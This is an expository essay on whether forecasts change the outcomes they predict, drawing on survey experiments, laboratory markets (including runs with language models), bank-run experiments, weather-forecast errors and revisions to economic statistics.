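Participants in a survey may work out what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Their answers may also move towards any number they have just seen. Roth and Wohlfart ran extra experiments to check for both. To test for the first, they told some participants that the researchers expected them to be more optimistic about the economy, and this barely changed the answers. To test for the second, they told others that legal immigrants made up 5% of the US population in 1970. This had no effect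 on recession expectations, whereas a forecast of a 5% chance of recession had a large one.

People who had been unemployed before, or who lived in high-unemployment areas, became more worried about their own jobs when they thought a recession was likely. Participants trying to please the researchers would have had little reason to produce that pattern.

Recorded, expensive decisions are a better safeguard against people acting to please researchers. Bottan and Perez-Truglia's letters carried a university logo and mentioned a research study, so owners could tell they were being studied. But the average home in the study was listed at $575,000, and few people would turn down an offer of that size to please a researcher. The timing is also consistent with the letters causing the effect, which was estimated to be close to zero before they arrived and grew over the following weeks as owners opened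 them.

### Effects that fade

Two weeks after Roth and Wohlfart's survey, the effect on recession beliefs had shrunk to about 40% of its original size. Some people had probably forgotten the forecast. 65% also said they had followed economic news in the meantime, and news that reaches both groups pulls their beliefs together. Follow-up surveys are the usual way to measure fading, but a third of the participants did not return for this one, and the remaining gap in beliefs was too small to divide by reliably. Roth and Wohlfart therefore reported only the undivided effects.

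In Italy, the effect of a single message on firms' inflation expectations had largely faded within six months. The Bank of Italy therefore sent the same firms the latest figure every quarter, which kept their expectations different from those of the uninformed firms for years. Repeated updates are also closer to how the public encounters real forecasts, which newspapers repeat and forecasters update.

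The effects on behaviour can last longer than this, since an owner who turns down one buyer may not soon find another. Twenty-eight weeks after the letters began to arrive, the chance that a home had sold was still 0.295 percentage points lower for each extra point of growth, a drop not much smaller than the 0.35 at 12 weeks.

### One message, several beliefs

Dividing by the change in one belief assumes that the information affected behaviour only through that belief. This assumption may not hold for the Italian firms. Over the whole period, those that came to expect higher inflation also became gloomier about the Italian economy, their own sales and their access to credit, so they may have cut jobs because they expected a slump rather than because they expected prices to rise.

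After interest rates fell close to zero in late 2014, information about higher inflation made firms more optimistic and no longer led them to cut jobs. Coibion and colleagues suggest that when interest rates are stuck, higher expected inflation makes borrowing cheaper in real terms and so raises demand. They add that firms may instead have started to attribute inflation to strong demand rather than expensive supplies, and that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

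Researchers can at least find out which other beliefs changed. The Italian survey asked firms why they expected to change their prices, and those expecting higher inflation cited more expensive raw materials. To separate the effects of two beliefs, researchers would need a second randomly assigned message that changed those beliefs in a different ratio than the first did.

Mistaken beliefs can also offset each other. *Correlated Beliefs* (Choukhmane and Earnest, 2026) gives the example of a household that is too optimistic about both its future earnings and how long its members will live. The first mistake leads it to save too little and the second to save too much, so it may end up saving the right amount. An accurate forecast of its earnings alone would then lead it to save too much.

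None of this undermines the estimate of the total effect. If people randomly chosen to receive letters sell fewer homes than people who weren't, the letters caused the difference, whichever beliefs they changed.

### When everyone sees the same forecast

An experiment that informs a few people measures how they behave while everyone around them carries on as before. A published forecast changes other people's behavior too. Suppose 200 homes are for sale in a town and 80 buyers arrive, so 40% of the homes would normally sell. A researcher tells 100 of the owners that prices will rise. Five of them turn away buyers they would otherwise have accepted, and those buyers purchase from uninformed owners instead. As a result, 35 informed owners and 45 uninformed owners sell. The measured effect is 10 percentage points, but 80 homes still sell, as they would have without the forecast.

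If all 200 owners had seen the forecast, the disappointed buyers would have had no uninformed owners to turn to. They might have offered more, which would have helped the forecast come true, or they might have given up. The experiment can't show which, because Bottan and Perez-Truglia compare owners within the same local market, and that comparison can't detect a change that affects all of them.

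In Italy, showing firms an inflation figure one point higher raised their expectations by 0.57 points, and each point of expected inflation raised their own prices by 0.2 points. As a rough estimate, if every firm responded this way and nothing else changed, a figure one point higher would raise inflation by about 0.1 points. With the larger price effect from the years of near-zero interest rates, the increase would be about 0.4 points.

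A recent Italian experiment may suggest a stronger feedback loop. Guglielminetti and Loberto, in *Inflation expectations and price-setting decisions*, gave estate agents randomly assigned information about inflation and followed their listings on a large website. Each extra percentage point of expected inflation raised their asking prices by a full percentage point. But buyers don't have to pay the asking price, and if every agent raised prices at once, fewer buyers might be able to afford them.

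These calculations fail because other things do change. Firms watch their competitors, so a price rise that one firm would not risk alone may be safe when all firms make it. The central bank may raise interest rates. People also react differently when they know others have seen the same forecast. A farmer who privately learns that the monsoon will come early may plant more cotton, but one who knows every farmer has heard the news may expect a glut and plant less, like the growers in Buck's wheat example. Economists study this kind of feedback in laboratory markets, where the participants' forecasts set the price.

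Randomising whole communities partly solves the problem. Burlig and colleagues gave the same treatment to all the farmers in their main sample from a village and kept the villages well apart. They found no sign that the forecast had changed the beliefs of other farmers in the same villages, though they could not rule out that neighbours copied planting decisions or that prices changed. But they sampled only 5 to 10 farmers in each village, where the average was about 400 households, and that is too few to have much effect on local wages, let alone the price of cotton.

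Researchers could inform every household in some villages and none in others, and so measure the effect on wages and prices within a village. They can't do this within a single country when everyone in it sees the forecast. The Bank of Italy's survey had the same problem on a small scale before 2012, when it gave the latest inflation rate to every participating firm. The firms' expectations followed inflation closely, but there were no uninformed firms to compare them with, so researchers can't tell from those years how much of this was due to the survey.

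## When do forecasts make themselves true in laboratory markets?

In a laboratory, researchers can run many small, separate economies. In a *learning-to-forecast experiment*, participants do nothing but predict a price, and the experimenters pay them for accuracy. A computer sets the price from the average of their forecasts.

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, compared two kinds of market. They put 78 people, mostly students, into 13 groups of six, and each group forecast the price in its own market for 50 periods. Participants saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not anyone else's. They knew roughly how the market worked, but not the formula. A perfect forecast earned half a euro, and one that missed by 7 points or more earned nothing.

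Seven groups forecast the price of a financial asset. When they predicted a higher price, simulated traders bought more of the asset, which pushed the price up. Economists call this *positive feedback*. The rule was

price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + noise.

The other six groups forecast the price of a product such as a crop. When they predicted a higher price, simulated producers made more of it, which pushed the price down, as in Buck's wheat example. This is *negative feedback*, and the rule was

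price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + noise.

The noise was usually less than one point either way. Under both rules, an average forecast of 60 produces a price of 60. This is the *fundamental value*, the price that dividends, costs and demand alone would justify. But an average forecast of 70 produces a price of (20/21) × 73, or about 69.5, under the first rule, and (20/21) × 53, or about 50.5, under the second.

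| Average forecast | Price under positive feedback | Forecast error | Price under negative feedback | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60.0 | 0 | 60.0 | 0 |
| 65 | 64.8 | 0.2 | 55.2 | 9.8 |
| 70 | 69.5 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 19.5 |
| 90 | 88.6 | 1.4 | 31.4 | 58.6 |

Raising the average forecast by one point raises the price by about 0.95 points in one market and lowers it by the same amount in the other. Outside the laboratory, researchers have to estimate the size of this effect.

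### Fast convergence and slow swings

Under negative feedback, prices fluctuated at first and then typically settled near 60 within ten periods. Under positive feedback, they moved in slow waves or hovered slightly above or below 60, and four of the seven groups had large swings.

In an earlier report on the experiment, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), Heemeijer and colleagues measured how soon most members of each group could forecast within 5% of the actual price. This took until period 4 under positive feedback and period 8 under negative feedback. So members of the positive-feedback groups agreed sooner, even though they couldn't see each other's forecasts, but often on prices far from 60.

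The main reason is that participants followed trends. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) reports that participants under positive feedback added, on average, about two-thirds of the latest price change to their forecasts, while those under negative feedback ignored the trend. Suppose the price has just risen from 66 to 68, and everyone under positive feedback predicts 68 + 0.67 × 2, or about 69.3. The price then rises to 68.9 because everyone predicted a rise. But the rule that sets the price always pulls it slightly towards 60, so the next rise is smaller, and the price peaks at about 69 and then falls.

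One person who mistakenly enters a forecast 100 points too high moves the group's price by about 16 points. The price soon recovered from such mistakes under negative feedback, but under positive feedback they sometimes set off new swings. A mistake in period 7 left one group with the lowest earnings in the asset market.

### Accurate forecasts of the wrong price

Most participants earned close to the maximum in both markets, including those whose prices stayed well away from 60. If all six members of a group forecast the same number *f*, each of them misses by

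(*f* − 60) / 21 under positive feedback, and 41 × (*f* − 60) / 21 under negative feedback,

ignoring the noise and whether the miss is too high or too low. The same mistake about the fundamental value therefore leads to a forecast error 41 times as large under negative feedback. Members of a group that shares a forecast more than about 3.6 points from 60 earn nothing, so they soon learn that they are wrong. Under positive feedback, a group that forecasts 90 earns 96% of the maximum and has little reason to change its mind. *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria* stresses how important such nearly self-fulfilling outcomes are in real markets.

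Someone who knows the fundamental value can't profit from it in this market. If five members forecast 90 and the sixth forecasts the fundamental value, 60, the price is about 83.8. The sixth member misses by nearly 24 points and earns nothing, while the others miss by about 6 and still earn something. Paying members for accuracy therefore rewards them for predicting each other's forecasts.

This accuracy depends on prices moving gradually, because people who follow a trend forecast well only until it reverses. *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024), which pools 12 experiments with positive feedback and six with negative feedback, reports that positive feedback typically leads to lasting bubbles and crashes, and that forecast errors are much larger than under negative feedback.

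### Language models in the same markets

In an experiment that Hommes and other researchers published in 2008, participants had to look further ahead, because their forecasts of the next period's price set the current price. The pricing rule used the same numbers as the later positive-feedback rule but had no noise. In five of the six groups, the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods. The six groups' highest prices averaged about 13 times the fundamental value.

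In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment with 15 language models, none of them among today's strongest. At first, each market contained six copies of one model. Five models produced bubbles, one of them in only 40% of its runs. Three predicted 60 or very close to it. The other seven avoided bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased.

The researchers then put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times. About half the runs produced a bubble, even though only two of the six models had formed bubbles on their own. Some bubbles began after 25 calm periods. Human experiments rarely repeat one market so often. The rule and the participants stayed the same across these runs, so the differences between them show how much can depend on chance.

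Gemini 3 Flash always predicted the fundamental value, 60, when it played against copies of itself. When it played with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that forms bubbles, it began at 60 but soon joined the bubbles by predicting what the others would do. It earned more than they did, and the bubbles became sharper.

It is less clear whether language models can stand in for people. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues repeated the 2009 experiment with two older models, they found the same broad contrast between the two markets. Under negative feedback, GPT-4 needed 10 to 15 periods to reach 60, and GPT-3.5 needed about 25. But GPT-4 did not converge in either market when it had access to its reasoning from only the previous period, so the results depend partly on how researchers set up the models.

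### One forecast that everyone sees

Participants in these markets keep their forecasts private. The results show how expectations move a price, but not what happens when someone publishes a prediction. Other experiments add a public forecast.

Arifovic and Jiang (2014), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, had groups of ten people play depositors at a bank. In each of 50 periods, every depositor chose to withdraw or wait. Each received 2 units if everyone waited and 1 if everyone withdrew. In one version, waiting paid better than withdrawing only if fewer than three people withdrew. If five withdrew, withdrawing paid 1.54 units and waiting paid 0.92.

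Before each decision, everyone saw a forecast that either "three or more" or "three or less" would withdraw. The researchers generated the forecasts at random and told participants so. The forecasts therefore contained no information.

Four of the six groups followed the forecasts throughout. On average, between 0.4 and 2.1 of their ten members withdrew after a low forecast, and between 7.8 and 8.5 after a high one. In the other two groups, too many members withdrew during early runs of low forecasts, so those forecasts were wrong. Members later ignored the forecasts and kept withdrawing.

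The forecasts had much less influence when the choice was easier. In a version where waiting was the better choice as long as more than two of the ten people waited, hardly anyone withdrew, and switching from a low forecast to a high one added 0.05 withdrawals. In another, where waiting was better only if more than nine waited, most people withdrew, and the same switch added 0.7. It added 5.1 in the version where people were least sure what others would do.

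The researchers also gave the forecasts a good track record by fixing the number of withdrawals in six practice periods so that every forecast came true. A forecaster without that record might have less influence.

Later results suggest that this influence is fragile. Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020), in *Ten Isn’t Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia to compare groups of 10 with groups of 78 to 90. Among 12 small groups with the payoffs that had made forecasts influential in 2014, only two were following the forecasts at the end. Six of the 12 also had the same chance as in 2014 of seeing a forecast repeated, and none of these followed the forecasts to the end.

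All eight large groups ended in a run on the bank, although one had followed the forecasts for a while. Questionnaire answers suggest that people were less sure what a large group would do, which made withdrawing the safer choice. Once a run had started, every forecast of many withdrawals came true, but people also withdrew after forecasts of few withdrawals, so the correct forecasts had no influence.

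People may also rely less on a forecast when they can watch each other. *Sunspots in the Laboratory* (Duffy and Fisher, 2005) tested meaningless public announcements about the price in a market with two possible equilibrium prices. The announcements always affected the outcome when traders submitted bids and offers without seeing anyone else's, but only occasionally when traders could see them.

A forecast can be self-fulfilling for one outcome and self-defeating for another, even when each person plays alone. In *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* (Petropoulos Petalas, van Schie and Hendriks Vettehen, 2017), 40 students inflated balloons on a screen. Each pump added money but risked bursting the balloon and losing the money. Before one set of 60 balloons, a message warned of "negative economic changes" that might make balloons burst sooner.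 Before another set, a message said that positive changes might make them burst later, but the odds of bursting were the same for every set.

After the warning, participants pumped less and burst 22 balloons on average, compared with 28 after the optimistic message. They also earned about 7% less. The warning was self-defeating for the number of bursts, but its suggestion of harder times was self-fulfilling for earnings.

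### What the experimenters build in

Heemeijer and colleagues built the feedback into their markets, so their results show how forecasts can influence prices but not how often they do. They chose the factor of 20/21 partly to make the two markets mirror images. They also removed any direct effect of the last price on the next one, so only forecasts and noise moved the price. The simulated traders acted on every forecast, whereas the homeowners and farmers in field experiments only partly believed what they read.

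A forecast far from the fundamental value can nearly fulfil itself only if the price depends almost entirely on forecasts. If a one-point rise in the average forecast raised the price by 0.5 points instead of 0.95, and everyone forecast 70, the price would be 65. Participants would lose about half their pay, which would give them a strong reason to revise their forecasts towards the fundamental value of 60.

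The payoffs in the bank-run experiments also gave participants a reason to do what others did, but participants in many groups still ignored the forecasts.

Prices converged faster under negative feedback because of how participants forecast as well as the pricing rule. If everyone had always predicted the last price, the gap between the price and 60 would have shrunk by about 5% a period in both markets, so a gap of 10 points would still have been about 6 points after ten periods. Under negative feedback, the price would also have alternated above and below 60. Participants under negative feedback closed the gap much faster because they stopped predicting the last price. Those under positive feedback followed trends, which kept the price away from 60 for longer.

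*Overreaction in Expectations with Endogenous Feedback* (Linta, 2026) also finds that people adjust to feedback. Some participants forecast a series that their forecasts could not affect. Others knew that a higher average forecast would tend to lower the outcome. Both groups overreacted to the latest figures, but the second group did so less. Linta's calculations suggest that people who ignored the feedback would have overreacted more.

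## What do weather forecast errors reveal about the influence of forecasts?

A weather forecast can't change the weather, so nobody has to estimate its influence on the outcome it predicts. But it can change what people do, and therefore how much harm the weather causes. Researchers can measure this effect on harm by comparing places or days that had the same weather but different forecasts.

Suppose a hurricane brings winds of 40 metres per second (m/s), about 90 miles per hour, to two similar counties. Forecasters predicted 40 m/s for the first county and 30 m/s for the second. The first suffers $100 million of damage and the second $150 million. Since the wind was the same, the extra $50 million came from how people responded to the lower forecast. This reasoning uses the forecast error as an instrumental variable, which is valid only under two assumptions.

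The first is that errors are unrelated to other causes of harm. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) defend this in *Fatal Errors*, a study of temperature forecasts and deaths. Forecasters who try to be accurate already allow for everything they know, so nothing they knew can explain their errors. But the errors can still be related to harmful weather that forecasters didn't foresee and researchers didn't measure. For example, a storm that suddenly strengthens near the coast will have stronger winds than forecast, and it may also push more seawater ashore than other storms with the same wind. Researchers would then wrongly attribute the extra water damage to the forecast.

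The second assumption is that the forecast affects the outcome only through behaviour. This is true of the physical damage but may not be true of the recorded damage, because officials who expected a disaster might count the damage more thoroughly, just as extra police patrols record more crime. The assumption is also much harder to defend when researchers want to measure the effect of one particular kind of behaviour, as in the monsoon study below.

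### Hurricanes

*The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024, revised February 2026) studies all 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States from 2005 to 2022. Each of its 95,263 observations is one county in one storm. Molina and Rudik rebuilt the official forecasts from the National Hurricane Center's records and models, and averaged each county's forecast wind speed over the three days before landfall.

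They first asked whether forecasts changed behaviour. Their measure was federal emergency spending on protection, which pays for things like evacuations, temporary levees and generators. Before Hurricane Irma, for example, Miami-Dade County received an award of over $13 million, which covered more than 9,500 hours of police overtime. Their regression was

protective spending = effect of forecast wind + effect of forecast rain + county's usual level + state's level in that storm + noise.

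The county and state terms limit the comparison to counties in the same state during the same storm, and adjust for what each county usually receives. Forecasts below 20 m/s made little difference. Counties with a forecast of 20–25 m/s received $4 million more than counties with a forecast under 5 m/s, and those with a forecast above 30 m/s received $36 million more. Hurricane-force winds start at 33 m/s.

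This regression doesn't control for the actual wind, and the spending records have no dates, so some of the money may have paid for search and rescue after the storm, in response to the wind itself. In their supplement, Molina and Rudik added the actual wind and rain to the regression, and the results did not change. They also compared counties with the same forecast and found that protective spending was not systematically higher where the storm turned out stronger.

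They then asked whether errors changed the damage:

damage = effect of wind error + effect of actual wind + the same two terms for rain + county's usual level + state's level in that storm + noise.

The study sorted actual wind speeds into 20 narrow bands so that the error term would not reflect the tendency of stronger storms to have larger forecast errors. The table compares counties where the forecast was too low with those where it was right or up to 2 m/s too high.

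| Forecast too low by | Extra damage per county | Extra federal spending on recovery per county |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 m/s | $47 million | $9 million |
| 8–10 m/s | over $220 million | over $20 million |

On average, each additional 1 m/s by which forecasts understated wind speed added about $27 million in damage and recovery spending, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly $4 million to $50 million. The increase was about $69 million in counties with hurricane-force winds, with no clear effect elsewhere. Errors of 8–10 m/s are rare (about 1.7% of observations), but the extra damage amounts to about 15% of the county's annual output.

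Storm surge is the most serious threat to this result. Flooding causes about 60% of hurricane damage, and Molina and Rudik had no data on surge. Their estimates hardly changed when they controlled for whether a county was on the coast and which side of the storm's track it lay on, but these are only proxies for the height of the water. Errors in measuring the wind are less worrying because they would tend to hide the effect. Among counties with the same recorded wind, those with lower forecasts would on average have had slightly weaker actual winds, and so less damage.

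As with the Wisconsin counsellors, the comparison may also overstate the total effect if states move crews from counties with mild forecasts to counties with severe ones.

### What greater accuracy is worth

Forecasts that were too high slightly reduced damage. This doesn't mean forecasters should exaggerate, since unnecessary protection costs money and people may stop trusting the forecasts.

To estimate the value of more accurate forecasts, Molina and Rudik needed to count the cost of protection as well as the damage, but most private precautions leave no record. They therefore assumed that people already choose the level of protection that minimises their total expected cost. At that level, a little more protection costs about as much as it saves, so the calculation can leave out the small adjustments people make when forecasts improve slightly.

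Let σ be the standard deviation of forecast errors, a measure of their typical size. If costs after landfall rise by β for each unit of *squared* error, errors add about βσ² to the expected cost. The saving from a small reduction in σ, per m/s, is therefore

2 × σ × β.

In counties with hurricane-force winds, β was about $5.5 million, and σ averaged 1.4 m/s across the sample. The saving is 2 × 1.4 × 5.5, or about $15 million per county per storm. The formula will be wrong if people habitually prepare too little or too much, because changes in protection would then have a net value of their own.

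Before 2007, errors in forecasts of a hurricane's wind speed were shrinking by about 0.4% a year. That year the US government set up a project to improve the forecasts, and errors have since shrunk by about 3% a year. Molina and Rudik calculated what the 26 later hurricanes would have cost if errors had continued to shrink at the old rate. They estimate that the faster improvement reduced total costs by 19%, or an average of $2 billion per hurricane. An earlier draft of their study covered only 18 especially severe storms and put the average saving at $5 billion, according to *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts* (2024), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

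The counterfactual in this calculation is a less accurate forecast, not the absence of any forecast.

### Heat and cold

Hurricanes are rare, but every county has a temperature forecast every day. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine combined the National Weather Service's day-ahead forecasts with records of every death in the continental United States from April 2005 to July 2017, which gave them 13.6 million county-days. They controlled for the actual temperature and rainfall, each county's seasonal pattern, and anything that affected the whole country on a given date. They added up the effects over six days, in case a bad forecast only hastened deaths that would have happened a day or two later.

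The table shows how many more people died per 100,000 for each extra 1°C of error. The average death rate was about 2.2 per 100,000 a day.

| Forecast average temperature for the day | Forecast too cold | Forecast too hot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0°C | −0.005 | +0.013 |
| 0–15°C | +0.007 | +0.004 |
| 15–30°C | +0.013 | +0.002 |
| Above 30°C | +0.073 | +0.002 |

Only the two estimates of +0.013 and the one of +0.073 are statistically significant at the 5% level. In hot weather, a forecast that is 1°C too cold raises deaths by about 3% of a normal day's total, while one that is too hot does no detectable harm. In freezing weather the pattern reverses, so deaths seem to rise when a forecast makes dangerous weather look milder than it is.

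More accurate forecasts save lives because of this imbalance. If forecasts that were too hot prevented as many deaths on hot days as forecasts that were too cold caused, the errors would cancel out over a year, and better forecasts would not change the total. Shrader and his co-authors estimate that halving the typical error would save about 2,200 lives a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1,000 to 3,500. Very few of those lives would be saved on days above 30°C, because the average temperature across day and night rarely gets that high.

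The main threat is again unmeasured weather. A humid day might be both harder to forecast and deadlier than a dry day of the same temperature, but adding humidity, wind and air pollution to the regression made little difference. Official heat warnings didn't explain the result either, so most of the effect seems to come from ordinary forecasts.

There is also direct evidence that people acted on forecasts. In a national survey of how Americans spend their time, among hot days with the same actual temperature, a forecast 1°C higher was associated with 40 fewer minutes of leisure and more time on household tasks. Households also used slightly more electricity. These figures help explain how forecasts affected deaths, but they can't show which actions kept people alive.

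A later study, *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms* (Shrader, Thies and colleagues, 2026), explains why researchers must hold the actual temperature fixed even when forecasts are unbiased. Errors average out to zero across all days with a forecast of 35°C, but forecasts are too low on average for days that reached 35°C, because that group mostly excludes days that turned out cooler than forecast. Earlier research on heat and mortality that ignored forecasts therefore mixed the effect of heat with the effect of being surprised by it.

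The 2026 study also asked professional forecasters how accurate temperature forecasts would become. The median answer was that errors would fall by about half by 2100, which would reduce deaths on hot days by an estimated 18%, or 25% if progress is as fast as the most optimistic experts expect. Only 11 forecasters gave usable numbers, and the projection assumes that people will respond to a given error as they do now. If forecasts were rarely wrong, people might rely on them more, and a mistake could then do more harm.

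### The monsoon

At the end of each June, the India Meteorological Department forecasts how far the rainfall from July to September will differ from normal. Rosenzweig and Udry (2014), in *Forecasting Profitability*, used these public forecasts to study what farmers spend at planting time on seed, fertiliser and labour. The forecasts reached everyone, unlike the randomised monsoon forecasts in Telangana.

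Between 2005 and 2011, the rainfall forecasts had some success in four villages in Maharashtra, where their correlation with actual rainfall was about 0.27, but none in two villages in Andhra Pradesh. Across all six villages, farmers spent about 1.5% more at planting for each percentage point of extra forecast rain. In the Andhra Pradesh villages, the response was less than a third of that in Maharashtra and not distinguishable from zero. In a larger sample of 2,219 farmers across India, responses were also stronger where forecasts were more accurate.

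When Rosenzweig and Udry added the rain that later fell to their regression, the forecast still predicted farmers' spending at planting, but the rain did not. This suggests that farmers were not just following their own signs of rain. Where official forecasts are good, a farmer who can read local signs will tend to agree with them, and might have planted more even without the forecast. But if farmers had been following their own accurate signs, the later rain should have predicted their spending too.

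Rosenzweig and Udry then used the forecast as an instrument for this spending to estimate how much the spending added to profits at a given level of rainfall. This method is valid only if the forecast affects profits solely through what the farmer spends at planting, and they discuss three ways this assumption could fail.

- **Other features of the rain.** The forecast might be related to when the monsoon starts, which also affects profits. Among years with the same total monsoon rainfall, they found no such link.
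- **Wages and prices.** If every farmer in a village expects good rain, all of them want workers at once and wages rise. In a later paper, *Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor*, they found that rural wages do respond to forecasts where the forecasts are accurate. The 2014 study deals with this by comparing farmers in the same village and year, who face the same wages but respond differently to the forecast because they have different amounts of land and irrigation.
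- **Money for later in the season.** A farmer who spends heavily at planting may be unable to pay for weeding or harvesting. To check, they looked at illness. Each sick day cost a family almost a third of a day's work on the farm but did not reduce profits, which suggests that farmers could afford to hire replacements.

The estimated return on spending at planting depended heavily on the rain. For a farmer already spending 12,000 rupees, another 10,000 added about 10,000 to profits in the driest conditions on record for these villages and over 50,000 in the wettest. So farmers were spending too little even for a dry year.

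More accurate forecasts can still do harm when they are wrong. In a simulation for one Andhra Pradesh village, raising the correlation between forecast and rainfall from zero to 0.45 increased average profits by 6%. But in 14% of years, farmers earned less than they would have without a forecast, because it had wrongly predicted good rain. These losses presumably occurred when an optimistic forecast led farmers to spend far more than usual, since moderate increases in spending paid off even in dry years.

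### Forecasting the harm instead of the weather

A record of accurate wind forecasts is good evidence that the forecasts contained information, because no reaction to them could have made the wind match. A forecast of *damage*, however, can make itself wrong. If people take precautions because of it, the damage falls and the forecaster appears to have exaggerated, as did the agency whose list of risky firms prompted owners and banks to act.

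A forecast of the harvest could instead fulfil itself. If spending moderately more at planting raises profits whatever the rainfall, a forecast that persuades farmers to expect a good year, and so to spend more, will make the year somewhat better.

Researchers can hold the weather fixed when they study a forecast's influence, because the weather would have been the same under any forecast. They can't apply this method directly to forecasts of inflation or bankruptcy. Actual inflation already includes any effect of the forecast, so holding it fixed would remove the effect they want to measure. As a substitute, economists have tried using errors in official statistics about the past, because announcing a wrong figure can't change what already happened.

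## Do mistaken economic announcements move the economy?

When a government first reports how fast the economy grew, much of the data is still missing, so statisticians keep revising the figure for years. *Data Revisions as Shocks*, a preliminary paper by Cotton, Nakamura and Steinsson (2018), gives an example from 1992. The US government first put third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 1.3%, and later revised it to 4.1%. The first figure made the economy look weaker than it was. If growth tends to be slower after first figures that are too low than after ones that are too high, the announcements themselves may be responsible.

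Oh and Waldman (1990), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of False Announcements*, applied this idea to the US index of leading indicators. The index combines series that tend to turn before the wider economy, such as building permits and new orders, so a rise in it is in effect an official forecast of growth. If statisticians later revised the index down, the first announcement had been falsely optimistic. They found that false optimism generally led to faster growth. From 1976 to 1988, errors in the first announcements explained over 20% of the fluctuation in quarterly industrial production growth.

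Such a forecast could fulfil itself because firms buy from one another, so a firm that expects others to expand has a reason to expand too. But Cotton and colleagues point out that in Oh and Waldman's results, the total revisions had only a limited effect on later production, and the part of each revision made late had a stronger effect. This would make sense if firms looked at the figures only after the first corrections.

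Growth in one quarter normally helps predict growth in the next. In *The effect of GNP announcements on fluctuations of GNP growth*, Rodríguez Mora and Schulstad (2007) found that the true growth rate had no predictive power once they accounted for the government's first announcement. The announcements seemed to affect growth through investment.

### Figures that nobody had seen yet

Clements and Galvão (2008), in *First Announcements and Real Economic Activity*, in effect ran a placebo test. They replaced the first announcement with the estimate published three years after the quarter in question, and treated the estimate published after six years as the truth. The three-year estimate "predicted" the next quarter's growth better than the six-year estimate did. No firm could have reacted to a figure that didn't exist yet, so the way statisticians revise their data can produce this pattern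 even if no one responds to announcements.

*News or Noise?* (Mankiw and Shapiro, 1986) separates two kinds of error in early estimates. *Noise* is a measurement mistake, such as a clerical slip or an unrepresentative sample, and has nothing to do with how fast the economy really grew. *News* is information that statisticians didn't have when they made the first estimate. Suppose true growth is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, and the statistics office can't yet tell which. Its best estimate is 2%, which is too high whenever growth was weak. Weak growth tends to persist, so falsely optimistic announcements will tend to come before weak growth even if nobody reads them.

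Errors in an announcement help measure its influence only if they are noise (measurement error), but Mankiw and Shapiro found that revisions to US growth estimates looked like news (information unavailable when the first estimate was made). The errors were also large. When the first estimate showed no growth, one could be only 80% confident that the final annual rate would lie between −2.8% and +2.8%.

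Cotton and colleagues tried to isolate the noise in US growth figures from 1965 to 2016. The table shows the estimated effects of a first announcement that overstated last quarter's growth by one percentage point. The middle column gives the effect on growth in the current quarter, and the last column gives the effect on professional forecasters' estimates of that growth.

| Controls, each row adding to the one above | Effect on growth (points) | Effect on forecasters' beliefs (points) |
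|---|---|---|
| None | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Past GDP growth | +0.30 | +0.37 |
| Past consumption growth | +0.24 | +0.25 |
| Past investment growth | +0.21 | +0.25 |
| Past industrial production growth | −0.16 | +0.06 |

Controlling for past growth removes the bias from news, which is why the estimate rises from 0.08 to 0.30. Dividing 0.30 by 0.37 gives about 0.8, which suggests that the economy grows 0.8 points more for each extra point of growth forecasters expect. This would be a very strong self-fulfilling effect.

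The effect disappears in the last row, where neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. This happens because errors in the announcements are partly predictable. When industrial production has been growing fast, first announcements tend to be too high and the economy also tends to grow fast in the next quarter, so industrial production is a confounder.

The −0.16 is not good evidence that beliefs have no effect on growth, though. The errors that remain in that row hardly change what forecasters believe, so they can't show what a change in beliefs would do.

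Seasonal adjustment causes a different problem, because later events can create the error. Statisticians adjust each figure for the usual ups and downs of the year. If output suddenly plunges, their software classifies the figure as an outlier and attributes much of the fall to the season, so the published fall is too small. If output is still low in the next period, the software classifies the fall as a slump and revises the first figure down. The continuing slump therefore makes the earlier announcement too optimistic, rather than the optimistic announcement causing the slump. In simulations by Cotton and colleagues, the first estimate of growth during a sharp fall was 2.5 points too high on average. Without the forecasting step that treats unusual figures this way, the error was 0.09 points.

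Errors that statisticians corrected only after more than five years should avoid this problem, since the seasonal pattern has mostly settled by then. With only past growth as a control, each point of overstatement raised growth by an estimated 0.61 points. Adding industrial production as a control reduced the estimate to 0.16, again indistinguishable from zero. Cotton and colleagues suggest that the cause is industry's shrinking share of the US economy. The older methods gave industry too much weight, so they overstated growth most when industry was booming.

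These problems could make Oh and Waldman's 20% estimate too high or too low. A better test needs errors with a known origin.

### Optimists at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts growth for all its member countries, and 75% of national authorities in one survey agreed that the forecasts were valuable inputs to their economic policy. A *mission chief* leads the team for each country and strongly influences that country's forecast. The IMF often moves these chiefs between countries, and some are habitually more optimistic than others. *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (Beaudry and Willems, 2018) used these moves as an instrument for over-optimism in the forecasts.

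A recession that nobody foresaw makes the earlier forecast too optimistic by definition, so they measured each chief's optimism only from forecasts for other countries. If a chief had worked on Albania, Rwanda and Thailand, they used the errors for Albania and Thailand to predict the error for Rwanda. Their data covered 705 chiefs since 1990, of whom 475 had led teams for more than one country.

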